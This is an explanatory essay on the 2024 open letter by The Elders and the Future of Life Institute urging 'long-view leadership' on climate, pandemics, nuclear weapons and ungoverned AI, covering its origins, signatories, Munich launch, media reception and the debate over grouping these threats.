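# The 2024 open letter on existential threats by The Elders and the Future of Life Institute

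## How The Elders and the Future of Life Institute came to share a list of threats, 2007 to 2023

On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter to world leaders about four dangers: the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI", meaning AI developed without adequate public rules. They asked for "long-view leadership", in which leaders look past electoral cycles, base decisions on evidence and serve future generations as well as people alive today. The Elders are a small group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior international officials. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology and gives grants for work on them.

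A year earlier, the two organisations had different lists of threats. The Elders had just adopted a strategy on climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons that mentioned AI only briefly, in one sentence. FLI listed all four threats but campaigned almost entirely on AI and nuclear war.

### The Elders and their review of 2022

Nelson Mandela founded The Elders in 2007. At the start of 2023 the group had eleven active members. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had chaired it since 2018, with the former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the Mozambican politician Graça Machel as her deputies. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, became the twelfth member that September.

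None of The Elders speaks for a government, and they regard this as the source of their influence. In their strategic framework for 2018 to 2022, they argued that others can trust former leaders who "are no longer thinking about their next career opportunity". They use private diplomacy, which consists of confidential meetings with heads of government, ministers and the parties to a conflict, and public advocacy through speeches, articles, statements and visits to places in crisis. They aimed to lend moral weight, sparingly, to a case that others were already making, and did not consider themselves campaigners.

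The Elders have a small organisation behind them. Its secretariat grew from 17 people to 21 during 2023, according to *Global Threats, Global Solutions* (2023), their review of that year. The Charity Commission for England and Wales, in *Financial history THE ELDERS FOUNDATION*, records an income of £3.30 million in 2022 and £3.49 million in 2023, nearly all of it from donations. The Elders accept no government money because they are trying to influence governments.

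Under the 2018 framework, this small staff supported six programmes: ethical leadership and multilateral cooperation (addressing problems through agreements and institutions shared by many states), climate change, conflict, refugees and migration, universal health coverage, and access to justice. Nuclear weapons were a new topic within the first programme, and pandemics had no programme of their own.

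In 2022, as that framework was ending, the secretariat reviewed where the work had made a difference. Claire Ireland, its director of programmes, described the review to a journalist in Manocha (2024), *Interview with Claire Ireland (The Elders)*. She said the group had been "spread very thin" and was trying to do too much. In her view, it was good at convening people at the multilateral level, but a dozen people scattered across the world could not sustain work inside single countries. She also admitted that under the old strategy the organisation had at times claimed impact it did not have.

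Ireland described climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as threats that only global cooperation can address, and The Elders thought they were most useful in that area. The new list therefore reflects what they could do as well as what they feared most. Ireland gave this account as a staff member after the review, but it fits the documents from before and after, which show that the number of programmes fell from six to four.

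### The strategy of January 2023

The Elders launched the resulting strategy in Washington in January 2023, alongside the unveiling of the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept the Clock since 1947 as a symbol of how close humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. That month the *Bulletin* set it to 90 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former president of Mongolia who had joined Robinson at the unveiling, explained the choice of occasion in *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough*. He attributed the new setting to Russia's war on Ukraine, President Putin's nuclear rhetoric, and the slower threats that The Elders had just made their priorities. Four Elders then presented the strategy in Washington to the president of the World Bank and others.

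The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* has three programmes on "existential threats" and a fourth on conflict, which The Elders treat as both a threat in itself and a risk factor for the others. War between nuclear powers is the obvious example, but they also name conflict as a risk factor for pandemics.

| Programme | Goal | Some of the intended work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate crisis | Contain the planetary emergency and protect the most vulnerable people through renewed global cooperation | Hold large emitters to policies that fit the 1.5°C limit on warming; press the G7 to end inefficient fossil fuel subsidies by 2025 |
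| Pandemics | Prepare the world for the next pandemic through a multilateral system with lasting finance and fair governance | Push for a pandemic treaty, a stronger World Health Organization and a standing leadership body |
| Nuclear weapons | Free current and future generations from the threat of nuclear destruction | Get nuclear states to treat the threat as more urgent; protect arms control agreements; bring new people into the field |
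| Conflict | Improve peace and security through respect for international law and more inclusive dialogue | Talk privately to all sides, at first over Ukraine and Israel/Palestine; press for reform of the UN Security Council |

People use "existential threat" in two senses. When The Elders announced the strategy, they wrote of threats that "put all humanity at risk", and added that *some* of these endanger the very existence of human life. Their category is therefore wider than extinction and includes harm that has already begun; they cite extreme weather and a pandemic that killed millions. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly, to mean human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. COVID-19 fits the first sense but falls well short of the second. Usage varies even within The Elders, since Ireland told Manocha that all three threats "risk the survival of humanity",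 which is closer to the philosophers' meaning.

### Where AI stood

AI had no programme. It appears once in the strategy, in the nuclear section, where The Elders group it with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities as technologies that leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Less time, they reasoned, means a greater risk of nuclear war through accident or miscalculation. (Ireland later remembered the strategy as not referring to AI at all, which is nearly right.)

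The Elders' public position changed within months. After a board meeting in Seoul at the end of May 2023, they declared that without proper global regulation the pace of progress in AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". They called for a country or group of countries to use the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Their models were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear programmes.

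The Elders linked AI to threats already on their list, writing that uncontrolled AI could make an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic more likely. They also cited a recent statement in which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and leaders of the AI industry had listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others were therefore already grouping these threats together before The Elders signed the open letter with FLI.

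The Elders declared AI a threat but did not add a programme on it. Ernesto Zedillo, the former president of Mexico, wrote in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul* that uncontrolled AI was "an additional existential threat" that had become more prominent since the previous October, and that the group would respond to it across its existing programmes. Ireland explained to Manocha that the board was not sure it had a comparative advantage on AI, and mainly wanted to understand how AI might affect its other goals, particularly the nuclear one. The 2018 framework had set four questions for any new area of work: does it matter, will it work, should it be us, and is this the moment? The Elders seem to have been sure that AI mattered but unsure whether they were the right group to work on it.

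Later versions of the strategy support this. The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027*, as updated in February 2024, the month of the letter, has a different list of members from the original, but the sentence on decision time is unchanged and AI still has no programme. In the March 2025 update, the climate programme has become one on the "climate and nature crisis" and Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, is chair, while the single mention of AI remains.

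The Elders did adopt AI as a priority, although their strategy alone doesn't show it. The change appears in what their chairs wrote. In January 2024 Robinson, introducing The Elders' review of 2023, still counted three existential threats. She put global governance of AI last in a list of policy changes that should come from "long-view leadership", a phrase she was thus using before the letter came out. A year later, in The Elders' *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2024), Santos included "unregulated AI" among the existential threats, although the same review still describes three existential-threat programmes. AI eventually got its own page on their website, The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, with a stated goal like those of the older programmes.

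### The Future of Life Institute

FLI came to the same threats through technology. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Volunteers ran it at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Our mission* gives its purpose as guiding powerful new technologies so that they benefit life and do not cause disasters of the largest kind. There, FLI the organization also refers to reducing both "large-scale harm and existential risk", distinguishing two things that The Elders put under one name.

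The same page puts advanced AI, militarised AI and nuclear war at the centre of the Future of Life Institute's concerns, with climate change, biological risk and biodiversity as further topics. The institute's *About us* lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology as the technologies that matter most. That list leaves out climate change, the first item in The Elders' strategy.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, gave FLI a large, unconditional donation that serves partly as an endowment and allowed it to largely ignore fundraising. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) records about $10,000 of income for the year and $4.4 million of spending on its own activities. Buterin's money also paid for a $25 million programme of grants to reduce existential risk. When FLI introduced the programme, it remarked that COVID-19 had shown civilisation to be fragile.

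FLI described five of its 2022 grants. The largest, $1.11 million, went to Wise Ancestors, which conserves biodiversity by sequencing and banking genetic material. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk received $1 million, as did the Foresight Institute, for work that included its project on hopeful futures. An AI policy centre at Berkeley received $450,000. Separately, the *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced $3 million for research on the consequences of nuclear war.

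By 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had shifted its focus towards AI. Apart from the nuclear research, almost all the grants in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) went to work on AI, including $1.86 million to the research group FAR AI and $1.40 million to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests models for dangerous capabilities. That year FLI also produced a short film, *Artificial Escalation*, in which commanders from the United States, China and Taiwan have wired AI into their nuclear command systems and find events moving too fast to understand. The Elders had described the same danger in their one sentence on AI, so the two agendas plainly overlapped on this point before either organisation had reason to coordinate them.

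The Future of Life Institute's open letters covered a narrower range of subjects than its grants. Its index of them, *FLI Open Letters*, begins in 2015 and mostly lists letters on AI research, autonomous weapons and AI regulation. For the years before 2024, it includes two letters on nuclear weapons and none on climate change or pandemics. One supported a UN ban on nuclear weapons. The other, from October 2022, warned that the war in Ukraine could escalate into an all-out nuclear conflict between NATO and Russia. About a thousand people signed it, including seven Nobel laureates.

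In an open letter in March 2023, FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter made FLI widely known. More than 30,000 people signed it, about thirty times as many as had signed the nuclear letter five months before. The Elders issued their Seoul statement about ten weeks later. In it they cited the Center for AI Safety's appeal rather than FLI's, and they did not ask for a pause.

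### What each could offer the other

When the letter came out, The Elders wrote that the partners would draw on "our combined experience" to rally a coalition from politics, science, civil society, philanthropy and activism. In its report on 2023, the Future of Life Institute lists The Elders among the partners for whom it uses its press networks to place articles and secure interviews. The report is weak evidence of how closely the two worked together before the letter, because it came out in 2025 and the joint article it mentions, by Tegmark and Robinson in *Le Monde*, dates from March 2024.

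The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gave The Elders a grant of $294,160 for their Long-View Leadership project, according to FLI's *The Elders* (2025), published a year after the letter. The Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* shows a grant of $150,000 in 2023 for "a campaign and 2024 symposium on existential threats". The Elders thus had such a campaign in mind, and another funder for it, before the letter appeared, so the campaign should not be read as FLI's purchase.

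Anything beyond this is inference. FLI had spent years on the one subject where The Elders' board doubted its own standing. It also knew how to run a mass letter, which The Elders had never seen as their work. The Elders could reach serving heads of government. FLI describes its policy work as closing the gap between experts and the institutions with "the legitimacy and means to govern" technology, and former presidents are well placed to help with that. The Elders' three other threats would also have made a new appeal look less like a follow-up to the pause letter.

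The arrangement carried a risk for The Elders that Ireland had described less than two weeks before the letter came out, when she told Manocha that association with lobbying organisations "challenges their credibility". FLI does lobby, and in 2022 staff for advocacy in the European Union and the United States accounted for 15 per cent of its spending on its own activities.

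## The letter, its signatories and its launch in Munich, February 2024

The letter is about 550 words long in English and cites no sources. The Elders (2024) and FLI published it in seven languages. Because half the world's adults faced elections that year, they appealed to candidates as well as current leaders. They asked nothing of companies, whereas FLI had aimed its 2023 pause letter at AI laboratories.

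### The argument

The signatories begin with harm that people can already see: a changing climate, the deaths and costs of a pandemic, and wars in which there has been open talk of using nuclear weapons. They warn that worse could follow because some of the threats endanger life on earth. They discuss AI in a separate sentence, not among the visible harms, and write that "we do not yet know how significant" its emerging risks will be. They attach no such caveat to climate change, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

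This was weaker than The Elders' Seoul statement, which had no such caveat. The caveat is also easy to miss, because the summary at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* ranks "ungoverned AI" equally with the other three dangers. That phrase appears nowhere in the letter itself, so anyone who reads only the summary will see a firmer claim about AI than the one people signed. Perhaps a coalition this broad needed the softer wording.

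Most of the argument depends on the signatories' next claim, that the knowledge and resources to deal with the threats exist but too many leaders lack the will or the capability to act and prefer short-term fixes. If that is right, politics is the main obstacle. The signatories offer no support for the claim, and it is more convincing for some threats than for others. Countries know how to build wind and solar power and argue mostly about who should pay. But the signatories have just said that they cannot tell how large the risk from AI is, so they are poorly placed to say that the knowledge to handle it exists. A defender could answer that governments have long experience with treaties and inspections and can use it before anyone has measured the danger.

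Max Tegmark, FLI's president, came closest to offering evidence when he cited the ban on biological weapons and the recovery of the ozone layer as examples of countries meeting a crisis together. He did so in his launch statement, which appears in The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* In each case, though, states dealt with a single danger through a separate treaty.

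The proposed remedy is long-view leadership. Such leaders try to solve hard problems and don't settle for managing them, decide on the basis of evidence and reason, and listen to the people affected. They also have the strength to act against vested interests, which the signatories do not identify. (When Ban Ki-moon repeated this passage in a newsletter a month later, he wrote of leaders' "own vested interests", which shifts the suspicion from lobbies to the leaders themselves.) Five principles follow:

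1. Think past short political cycles, and deliver for people alive today as well as for later generations.
2. Recognise that lasting answers take compromise and collaboration.
3. Show compassion for everyone, through policies that respect equal dignity and rights.
4. Uphold international law, and accept that durable agreements need transparency and accountability.
5. Commit to hope in a shared future, and do not exploit past divisions.

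Only the principle about political cycles concerns time. The others restate what The Elders already stood for. Their 2023 strategy committed them to multilateralism, human rights, gender equality and dialogue between generations in all their work, and each of these has a counterpart in the letter. The line on dignity and rights borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the call for leaders specifies "women and men". "Long-view" therefore means good government in a broad sense. Juan Manuel Santos used the term this way in his introduction to The Elders' review of 2024, writing that long-view leadership means accepting the international rule of law and that nowhere had this been more critical than in Gaza.

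In her launch statement, Mary Robinson answered an obvious objection by saying that taking the long view does not mean neglecting today's problems, and that leaders should deliver for people who are struggling now. The principles themselves are harder to defend, because they describe a leader's character and most politicians could claim to meet them. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a president had failed to commit to hope.

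### The four requests

The requests are more concrete. Governments could "get to work now", the signatories write, on four things:

- agreeing how to finance the move to clean energy
- relaunching arms control talks to reduce the risk of nuclear war
- concluding an equitable pandemic treaty
- starting to build the global governance that would make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk"

None of these comes with a deadline, a sum of money or a named institution. The 2023 strategy gives some detail on the three older threats. The Elders wanted to shape a new climate finance goal, due by 2025, and to rework the development banks so that they could raise trillions. They also wanted new agreements on reducing nuclear risk. The equitable treaty they had in mind would remove barriers to vaccines, tests and treatments, including barriers that keep regions from making their own.

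The strategy has nothing comparable on AI. The letter also omits the treaty and safety agency that The Elders had sought in Seoul, as well as FLI's proposed pause. Diplomats were already negotiating the pandemic treaty and needed to finish it, whereas governments only had to make a start on AI and could plausibly claim to have done so by opening talks.

The climate request is also mild, and the letter does not mention fossil fuels. On launch day, Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* nevertheless described the request as financing the transition away from fossil fuels. Look to the Stars' *Global leaders sign Elders open letter calling for bold action* uses the same words, which probably come from the launch announcement.

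### What joins the four threats

The signatories attribute all four threats to short-term politics and say they require cooperation because no country can deal with them alone. Although The Elders had earlier linked AI to accidental nuclear war, the signatories do not describe how one threat might set off another. They also do not propose a single treaty or institution to cover all four. Each request would go to a different set of negotiators, though the same kind of leader would carry them all out.

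The strategy of January 2023 was different in this respect, though much of the letter's wording comes from the strategy's introduction. Some sentences are nearly identical, such as the one about "a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions", while others differ in revealing ways.

| Strategy, January 2023 | Letter, February 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| "a war in which the use of nuclear weapons has been openly raised" | "wars in which the use of nuclear weapons has been openly raised" |
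| "the very existence of human life on our planet" | "the very existence of life on earth" |
| "We are approaching a precipice" | "We are at a precipice" |
| "Nations lack the ability or will to manage these risks" | "too many of our leaders lack the political will or capability" |
| "the urgency of the interconnected existential threats we face" | "the urgency of the existential threats we face" |

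The plural "wars" presumably includes Gaza. The change from "human life" to "life on earth", taken literally, makes the claim much larger, because a great deal of life would survive a catastrophe that killed every human. The shift from blaming nations, as the strategy did, to blaming leaders suits an appeal in an election year.

The omission of "interconnected" matters most for the letter's joint framing of the four threats. Without that word, people could sign the letter without accepting any theory of how one disaster leads to the next, which makes the text easier to defend. It also leaves only political reasons for treating the threats together.

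The borrowing suggests that the draft was based on The Elders' strategy. The main additions are the principles, the requests and the passages on AI. The text doesn't show how much of the new wording came from FLI.

### Who signed

The Elders list 50 signatories on their website, 13 of their own members and 37 others. The table includes most of them, and some people fit in more than one row.

| Group | People named |
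| --- | --- |
| The Elders | All eleven active members at the time, and two retired ones, Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Lakhdar Brahimi |
| Other former heads of government | Gordon Brown (United Kingdom), Julia Gillard (Australia), Oscar Arias (Costa Rica) |
| Former ministers and international officials | Christiana Figueres (UN climate negotiations), Mohamed ElBaradei (International Atomic Energy Agency), Pascal Lamy (World Trade Organization), María Fernanda Espinosa (UN General Assembly), Izabella Teixeira (Brazil's environment ministry) |
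| Nobel Peace Prize laureates outside The Elders | Denis Mukwege, Leymah Gbowee, Shirin Ebadi, Muhammad Yunus, Arias, ElBaradei |
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark |
| Other scholars | The astronomer Martin Rees, the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
| Climate activists | Vanessa Nakate, Luisa Neubauer, Mitzi Jonelle Tan, Elizabeth Wathuti, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim |
| Philanthropists and business people | Mo Ibrahim, Nicholas Berggruen, Richard Branson, Paul Polman, Strive Masiyiwa, Jaan Tallinn |
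| Artists | Annie Lennox, Peter Gabriel |

Climate has the most specialists among the signatories. Those on nuclear weapons include ElBaradei and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Joy Phumaphi, who co-chairs an international board that monitors pandemic preparedness, is the clearest specialist on pandemics. Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave the AI passages scientific weight that The Elders lacked. Earth4All's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* adds that members of its own economics commission also signed.

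Most of the 37 co-signatories had no close tie to the organisers, but several had closer ties than the list shows. Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky were part of FLI, and Tallinn, whom the list identifies only as a co-founder of Skype, had helped to found it. Branson and Gabriel are patrons of The Elders, and Mukwege joined The Elders less than six weeks after the launch.

None of the fifty was a serving head of state or government when the letter came out, although Yunus took charge of Bangladesh's interim government that August. None ran a leading AI company either, although heads of AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. One would not expect serving leaders to sign an appeal to themselves, and the organisers may never have asked the AI executives. Still, the people best placed to carry out the requests were not among those named. (Jimmy Carter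 was not among them either, though Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges Action To Address AI, And Other Global Risks* counts him as a signatory.)

### How many signed

Published counts of the signatories range from about a hundred to more than four thousand, largely because some cover only invited signatories and others include the public. Look to the Stars gave "over 100" leading figures and Duncan more than 130. By March, Ban put the number at over 150, and The Elders say these initial signatories came from nearly 60 countries. The rise probably reflects late replies to invitations.

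Members of the public could add their names on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website. FLI's February 2024 newsletter, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, put the total above 2,500. FLI's page for the letter still showed only 2,672 in 2026, so by its figures hardly anyone signed after the first few weeks. The same page lists about twelve times as many signatures for the pause letter.

The Elders give higher figures than FLI, "nearly 4,000" in their review of 2024 and over 4,000 in their timeline of that year. FLI's number seems more reliable, because The Elders sent people to FLI's website to sign. The gap of about 1,300 might exist because The Elders added together signatures from several language versions, but this is a guess. FLI also put a signing form under its Chinese version, *呼吁世界各国领导人在生存威胁问题上展现长远领导力的公开信*.

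At one point in the review, The Elders describe all of the nearly 4,000 signatories as "global leaders, experts, and public figures", which cannot be right because anyone could sign the letter. Elsewhere in the review, they use that description only for the initial 150 or so. Santos more accurately describes the signatories as thousands of people from all walks of life.

### Munich

The Elders and FLI released the letter the day before the Munich Security Conference opened, though FLI's own listing dates it one day earlier. The annual conference brings together political leaders, military commanders and diplomats. Wolfgang Ischinger, the president of its foundation, signed the letter. According to Duncan, the signatories urged those attending to confront the threats directly. Silicon UK reported that the organisers also shared the text with governments around the world.

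They were competing with more immediate worries. In *Reflections on European Security, Militarization, Old-School Transatlanticism, and More*, Alt-Haaker and Naraghi Anderlini (2024) described the three days in terms including "alarm", "nostalgia" and "paralysis by shock". Naraghi Anderlini thought the biggest issue people were avoiding was Donald Trump's possible return.

The Elders sent a delegation, and Ban gives the fullest account of its work in his newsletter from the following month, *We need to see an urgent change of direction in global decision-making*. He calls the wars in Ukraine and Gaza the delegation's "central priority". The Elders discussed Ukraine's peace proposals with Andriy Yermak, the head of President Zelensky's office. They discussed Gaza with Jordanian foreign minister Ayman Safadi, EU foreign policy chief Josep Borrell and International Criminal Court prosecutor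 Karim Khan. In those meetings they raised the need for a ceasefire, accountability for atrocities by Israeli forces and Hamas, and a path to a Palestinian state.

They also pressed for donors to resume funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Donors had suspended funding after Israel alleged that some of the agency's staff had taken part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. In their review, The Elders note that they met Borrell shortly before the European Commission decided to pay €52 million. They believe their advocacy encouraged donors, but the only evidence they give that it influenced this payment is that the meeting came first.

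Ban also reports that the delegation raised arms control and the pandemic treaty with ministers and officials. He does not mention AI or climate change, but his account is a single newsletter to supporters, and a delegate may well have raised either subject informally. Still, the account fits The Elders' plans for private diplomacy on the two wars, for which a security conference was the natural place. The Elders' public message that week was about the four threats, while their private meetings mostly continued their older programme on conflict.

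Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of the World Health Organization, followed up on one of the letter's requests by raising the pandemic treaty negotiations with the Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide. She encouraged him to treat the treaty as a foreign policy priority, not just a matter for the health ministry. The Elders report that he responded positively and that their staff stayed in touch with his government about the talks.

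## How the joint framing was received and whether it holds

In Munich The Elders talked mainly about Ukraine and Gaza, but most people who read about the letter that week would have taken it for a warning about AI.

CNBC's launch-day report, available as Newsio's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer’s grandson urge action to stop AI* (2024), begins with AI and the climate crisis and mentions pandemics and nuclear weapons a paragraph later. Benzinga's *Richard Branson, Oppenheimer's Grandson And Other Notables Urge World Leaders* follows CNBC's report and keeps its order. TechSpot listed AI before the other three threats. The headline of Business Insider's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson among those warning about future AI risks* (2024) mentions only AI.

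Two outlets went further and applied the letter's strongest words to AI. Nunwick (2024), writing for the technology site Verdict, used "grave danger" for AI in *AI could pose ‘grave danger’ to the world, warns open letter*, though the signatories had used the phrase for all four threats together. She also reported them as saying that AI could make the climate crisis worse, a link they do not make. A Futurism item, reposted by Lifeboat Foundation as *Oppenheimer’s Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens “Life on Earth”*, similarly attached to AI a warning that the signatories had given about "some of these threats", not about AI in particular.

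The National, an Emirati newspaper, was the exception. Duncan wrote of "threats to humanity", kept the letter's order, with climate first and AI last, and quoted three of The Elders. One of them, Juan Manuel Santos, called for net zero and more pressure on big emitters. CNBC had interviewed Max Tegmark instead, which probably explains part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute also moved AI up the list, putting "ungoverned AI" first in its own newsletter that month.

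Charles Oppenheimer's name clearly attracted attention, and The Elders shared a clip of him explaining to CNN why he had signed. His grandfather helped build the atomic bomb, but the headlines that featured him were about AI and climate, and none mentioned nuclear weapons or pandemics. The appeal also looked like a follow-up to FLI's pause letter despite including these older threats, since both CNBC and Nunwick reminded readers of that letter.

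Independent commentators seem to have written very little about the letter. The clearest endorsements came from people and groups with a stake in it, such as Earth4All, which republished the text and had members among the signatories. This section therefore takes its arguments about the joint framing from the organisers and from an earlier dispute about a similar list.

### Tegmark's argument about mistakes

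Tegmark gave CNBC a reason for treating several threats alike. He said people have usually made technology safe by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, and the car and then the seatbelt, traffic lights and speed limits. But he argued that a single mistake with a powerful enough technology could be too terrible to learn from, so its makers have to work out beforehand what could go wrong, as the engineers of the moon landings did. He called this "safety engineering" and denied that it was "doomerism".

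The moon programme is an awkward example because NASA did learn from a fatal mistake. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and NASA redesigned the capsule. But Tegmark is worried about mistakes that might leave no one able to learn from them.

His argument also covers fewer threats than the letter. He applied it to nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI, but not to climate change. Climate change fits the argument poorly because the damage builds up over decades and countries can correct their policies along the way, though they cannot quickly remove the carbon dioxide they have already emitted. Natural pandemics also fit poorly, since health agencies learn a good deal from each outbreak. Tegmark's argument did give him a reason to group dangerous technologies together. He had made the same argument in an NPR article that, according to MIT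 News's summary, is only about advanced AI.

### The dispute of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which The Elders had cited in Seoul, is a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its critics wrote before The Elders' letter existed, but much of what they said applies to any list that puts AI beside older dangers.

Some objected that the statement set a hypothetical danger next to proven ones. This applies less to the letter's signatories, who admitted that they did not know how large the risks of AI would be. The same objection could also be made about nuclear war between great powers, since nobody has seen one or the famine that might follow, yet few people conclude that governments should wait for evidence. A stronger version of the objection is that researchers still dispute how AI would cause a catastrophe, and whether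 it would, whereas physicists know what a warhead does and can model the smoke from burning cities.

Others said that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In her launch statement, Mary Robinson denied that the long view means neglecting present problems, but this only partly answers the criticism. She was speaking of people's struggles in general, while the critics meant the harms of AI itself, such as discrimination by automated systems. FLI's own work is better evidence that an organisation can address both. In October 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter proposing three American policies against both current and future harms. In February 2024, the month of its letter with The Elders, it was also campaigning for a ban on non-consensual deepfakes with an actors' union, women's groups and others. It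 is less clear whether newspapers and ministers can attend to both, and coverage that month gave little space to present harms.

The Elders later came somewhat closer to the critics' view. In a 2026 declaration on AI, they and others, including Yoshua Bengio, said that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact".

Some also suspected that the statement served the industry. A company whose product might end the world looks important, and it may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sam Altman signed the statement while heading OpenAI, which Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, called the company "most aggressively pushing the frontier". This objection has less force against the letter, which no head of a leading AI company signed. After the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, The Elders also published Robinson's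 view that AI safety could not be left to voluntary agreements between corporations and a few countries, and that the rules should be binding.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein answered critics of the 2023 statement by arguing that AI, unlike nuclear weapons and pandemics, was the unregulated danger. Tegmark made a similar point to CNBC in an interview quoted by MIT News, saying that every other American industry has some kind of safety standard. The lack of regulation is a good reason to work on AI next, because early rules may achieve more than additions to the many rules that already cover other threats. But it does not show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, since a neglected threat can also be small.

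The reply is also out of date, because on 13 March 2024 the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act, which FLI welcomed as the world's first comprehensive AI law. The new European AI Office would be able to make large companies evaluate their models, and could fine those companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover.

Six days after that vote, Robinson and Tegmark put their joint case in *Le Monde*. The Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) says the article reflects on the need for "political courage" to deal urgently with the world's most pressing issues. In the same newsletter, FLI told lawmakers that they must have the courage to impose safety on AI companies from outside. Asking for courage makes sense when leaders know what to do but fear the consequences, as is roughly the case with fossil fuels. On AI, courageous leaders would still have to choose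 between untried proposals.

### What the threats have in common

The joint framing has a real basis, because all four threats cross borders and give governments a reason to do too little. Suppose a country with 2 per cent of the world's people could spend $1 billion on prevention and spare the world $10 billion of harm. If that harm would have fallen evenly across the world's population, the country saves itself only $200 million, so it loses by acting alone even though the world gains ten times the cost. Economists call this kind of prevention a global public good, and expect countries to provide too little of it unless they agree to share the cost.

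Elections make this worse because the spending comes now, the benefit may come after the minister has left office, and voters rarely reward anyone for preventing a disaster.

The same description, however, fits many other problems, such as the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, so it justifies including these four threats without explaining why the list contains only them. Other groups have chosen different threats. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) presents a report on five risks: climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The report omits natural pandemics and includes AI only in the narrow military role that The Elders had given it in their 2023 strategy.

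The differences between the four matter more once governments have to decide what to do.

| Threat | Who causes it | What outsiders can check | Main global treaties when the letter came out | How certain the harm is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate crisis | Almost everyone, large emitters most | Temperatures, fuel use and, less exactly, emissions from land | UN climate convention (1992), Paris Agreement (2015) | Already happening; its extent depends on future emissions |
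| Pandemics | Usually nature; possibly a laboratory accident or an attack | Outbreaks, if countries report them; secret weapons work hardly at all | International Health Regulations; Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors | Near certain to recur, with unknown timing and severity |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Test explosions, missiles and declared nuclear material; stored warheads with difficulty | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); a 1996 test ban not yet in force | Effects fairly well understood, probability unknown |
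| Ungoverned AI | A few leading companies, and whoever misuses their systems | Large data centres and chips; what a model will do, poorly | None devoted to it | Some harm already present; catastrophe disputed |

Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, would treat climate change as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a bet on prevention. Climate change is measured with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and institutions have worked on it for forty years. Few institutions work on the loss of human control over AI, and there is no settled way to measure the danger, but he thinks it could arrive sooner and be harder to reverse. His approach is a sensible way to keep both on one agenda while recognizing that the evidence for climate change is stronger. It doesn't settle how much money and attention each should get, which depends on the disputed probability of losing control over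 AI.

### Arms control as a model for AI and for carbon

People who want AI treaties often begin by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as The Elders did in Seoul in 2023. In April 2024, Chehadé argued in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* that scientists should do for AI what they had done for nuclear energy, the internet and DNA research. The comparison is more useful if one considers the parts of arms control separately.

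Nuclear arms control depends on scarce things that people can count. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors keep account of this material in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. In separate agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their missiles and warheads and used satellites and site visits to check compliance. Few governments were involved, and each had an obvious interest in knowing what the others had.

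For AI, the nearest thing to uranium is computing power. The Future of Life Institute's February 2024 newsletter summarised research that gave four reasons why governments could use it as a lever:

- They can detect it, because the largest training runs need huge data centres.
- They can deny it to someone, because chips are physical goods.
- They can measure it, by counting chips and their speed.
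- They can watch its supply, because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips.

That part of arms control carries over fairly well. Governments could register large data centres, inspect them and agree limits on the biggest training runs. According to the same research, such powers could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

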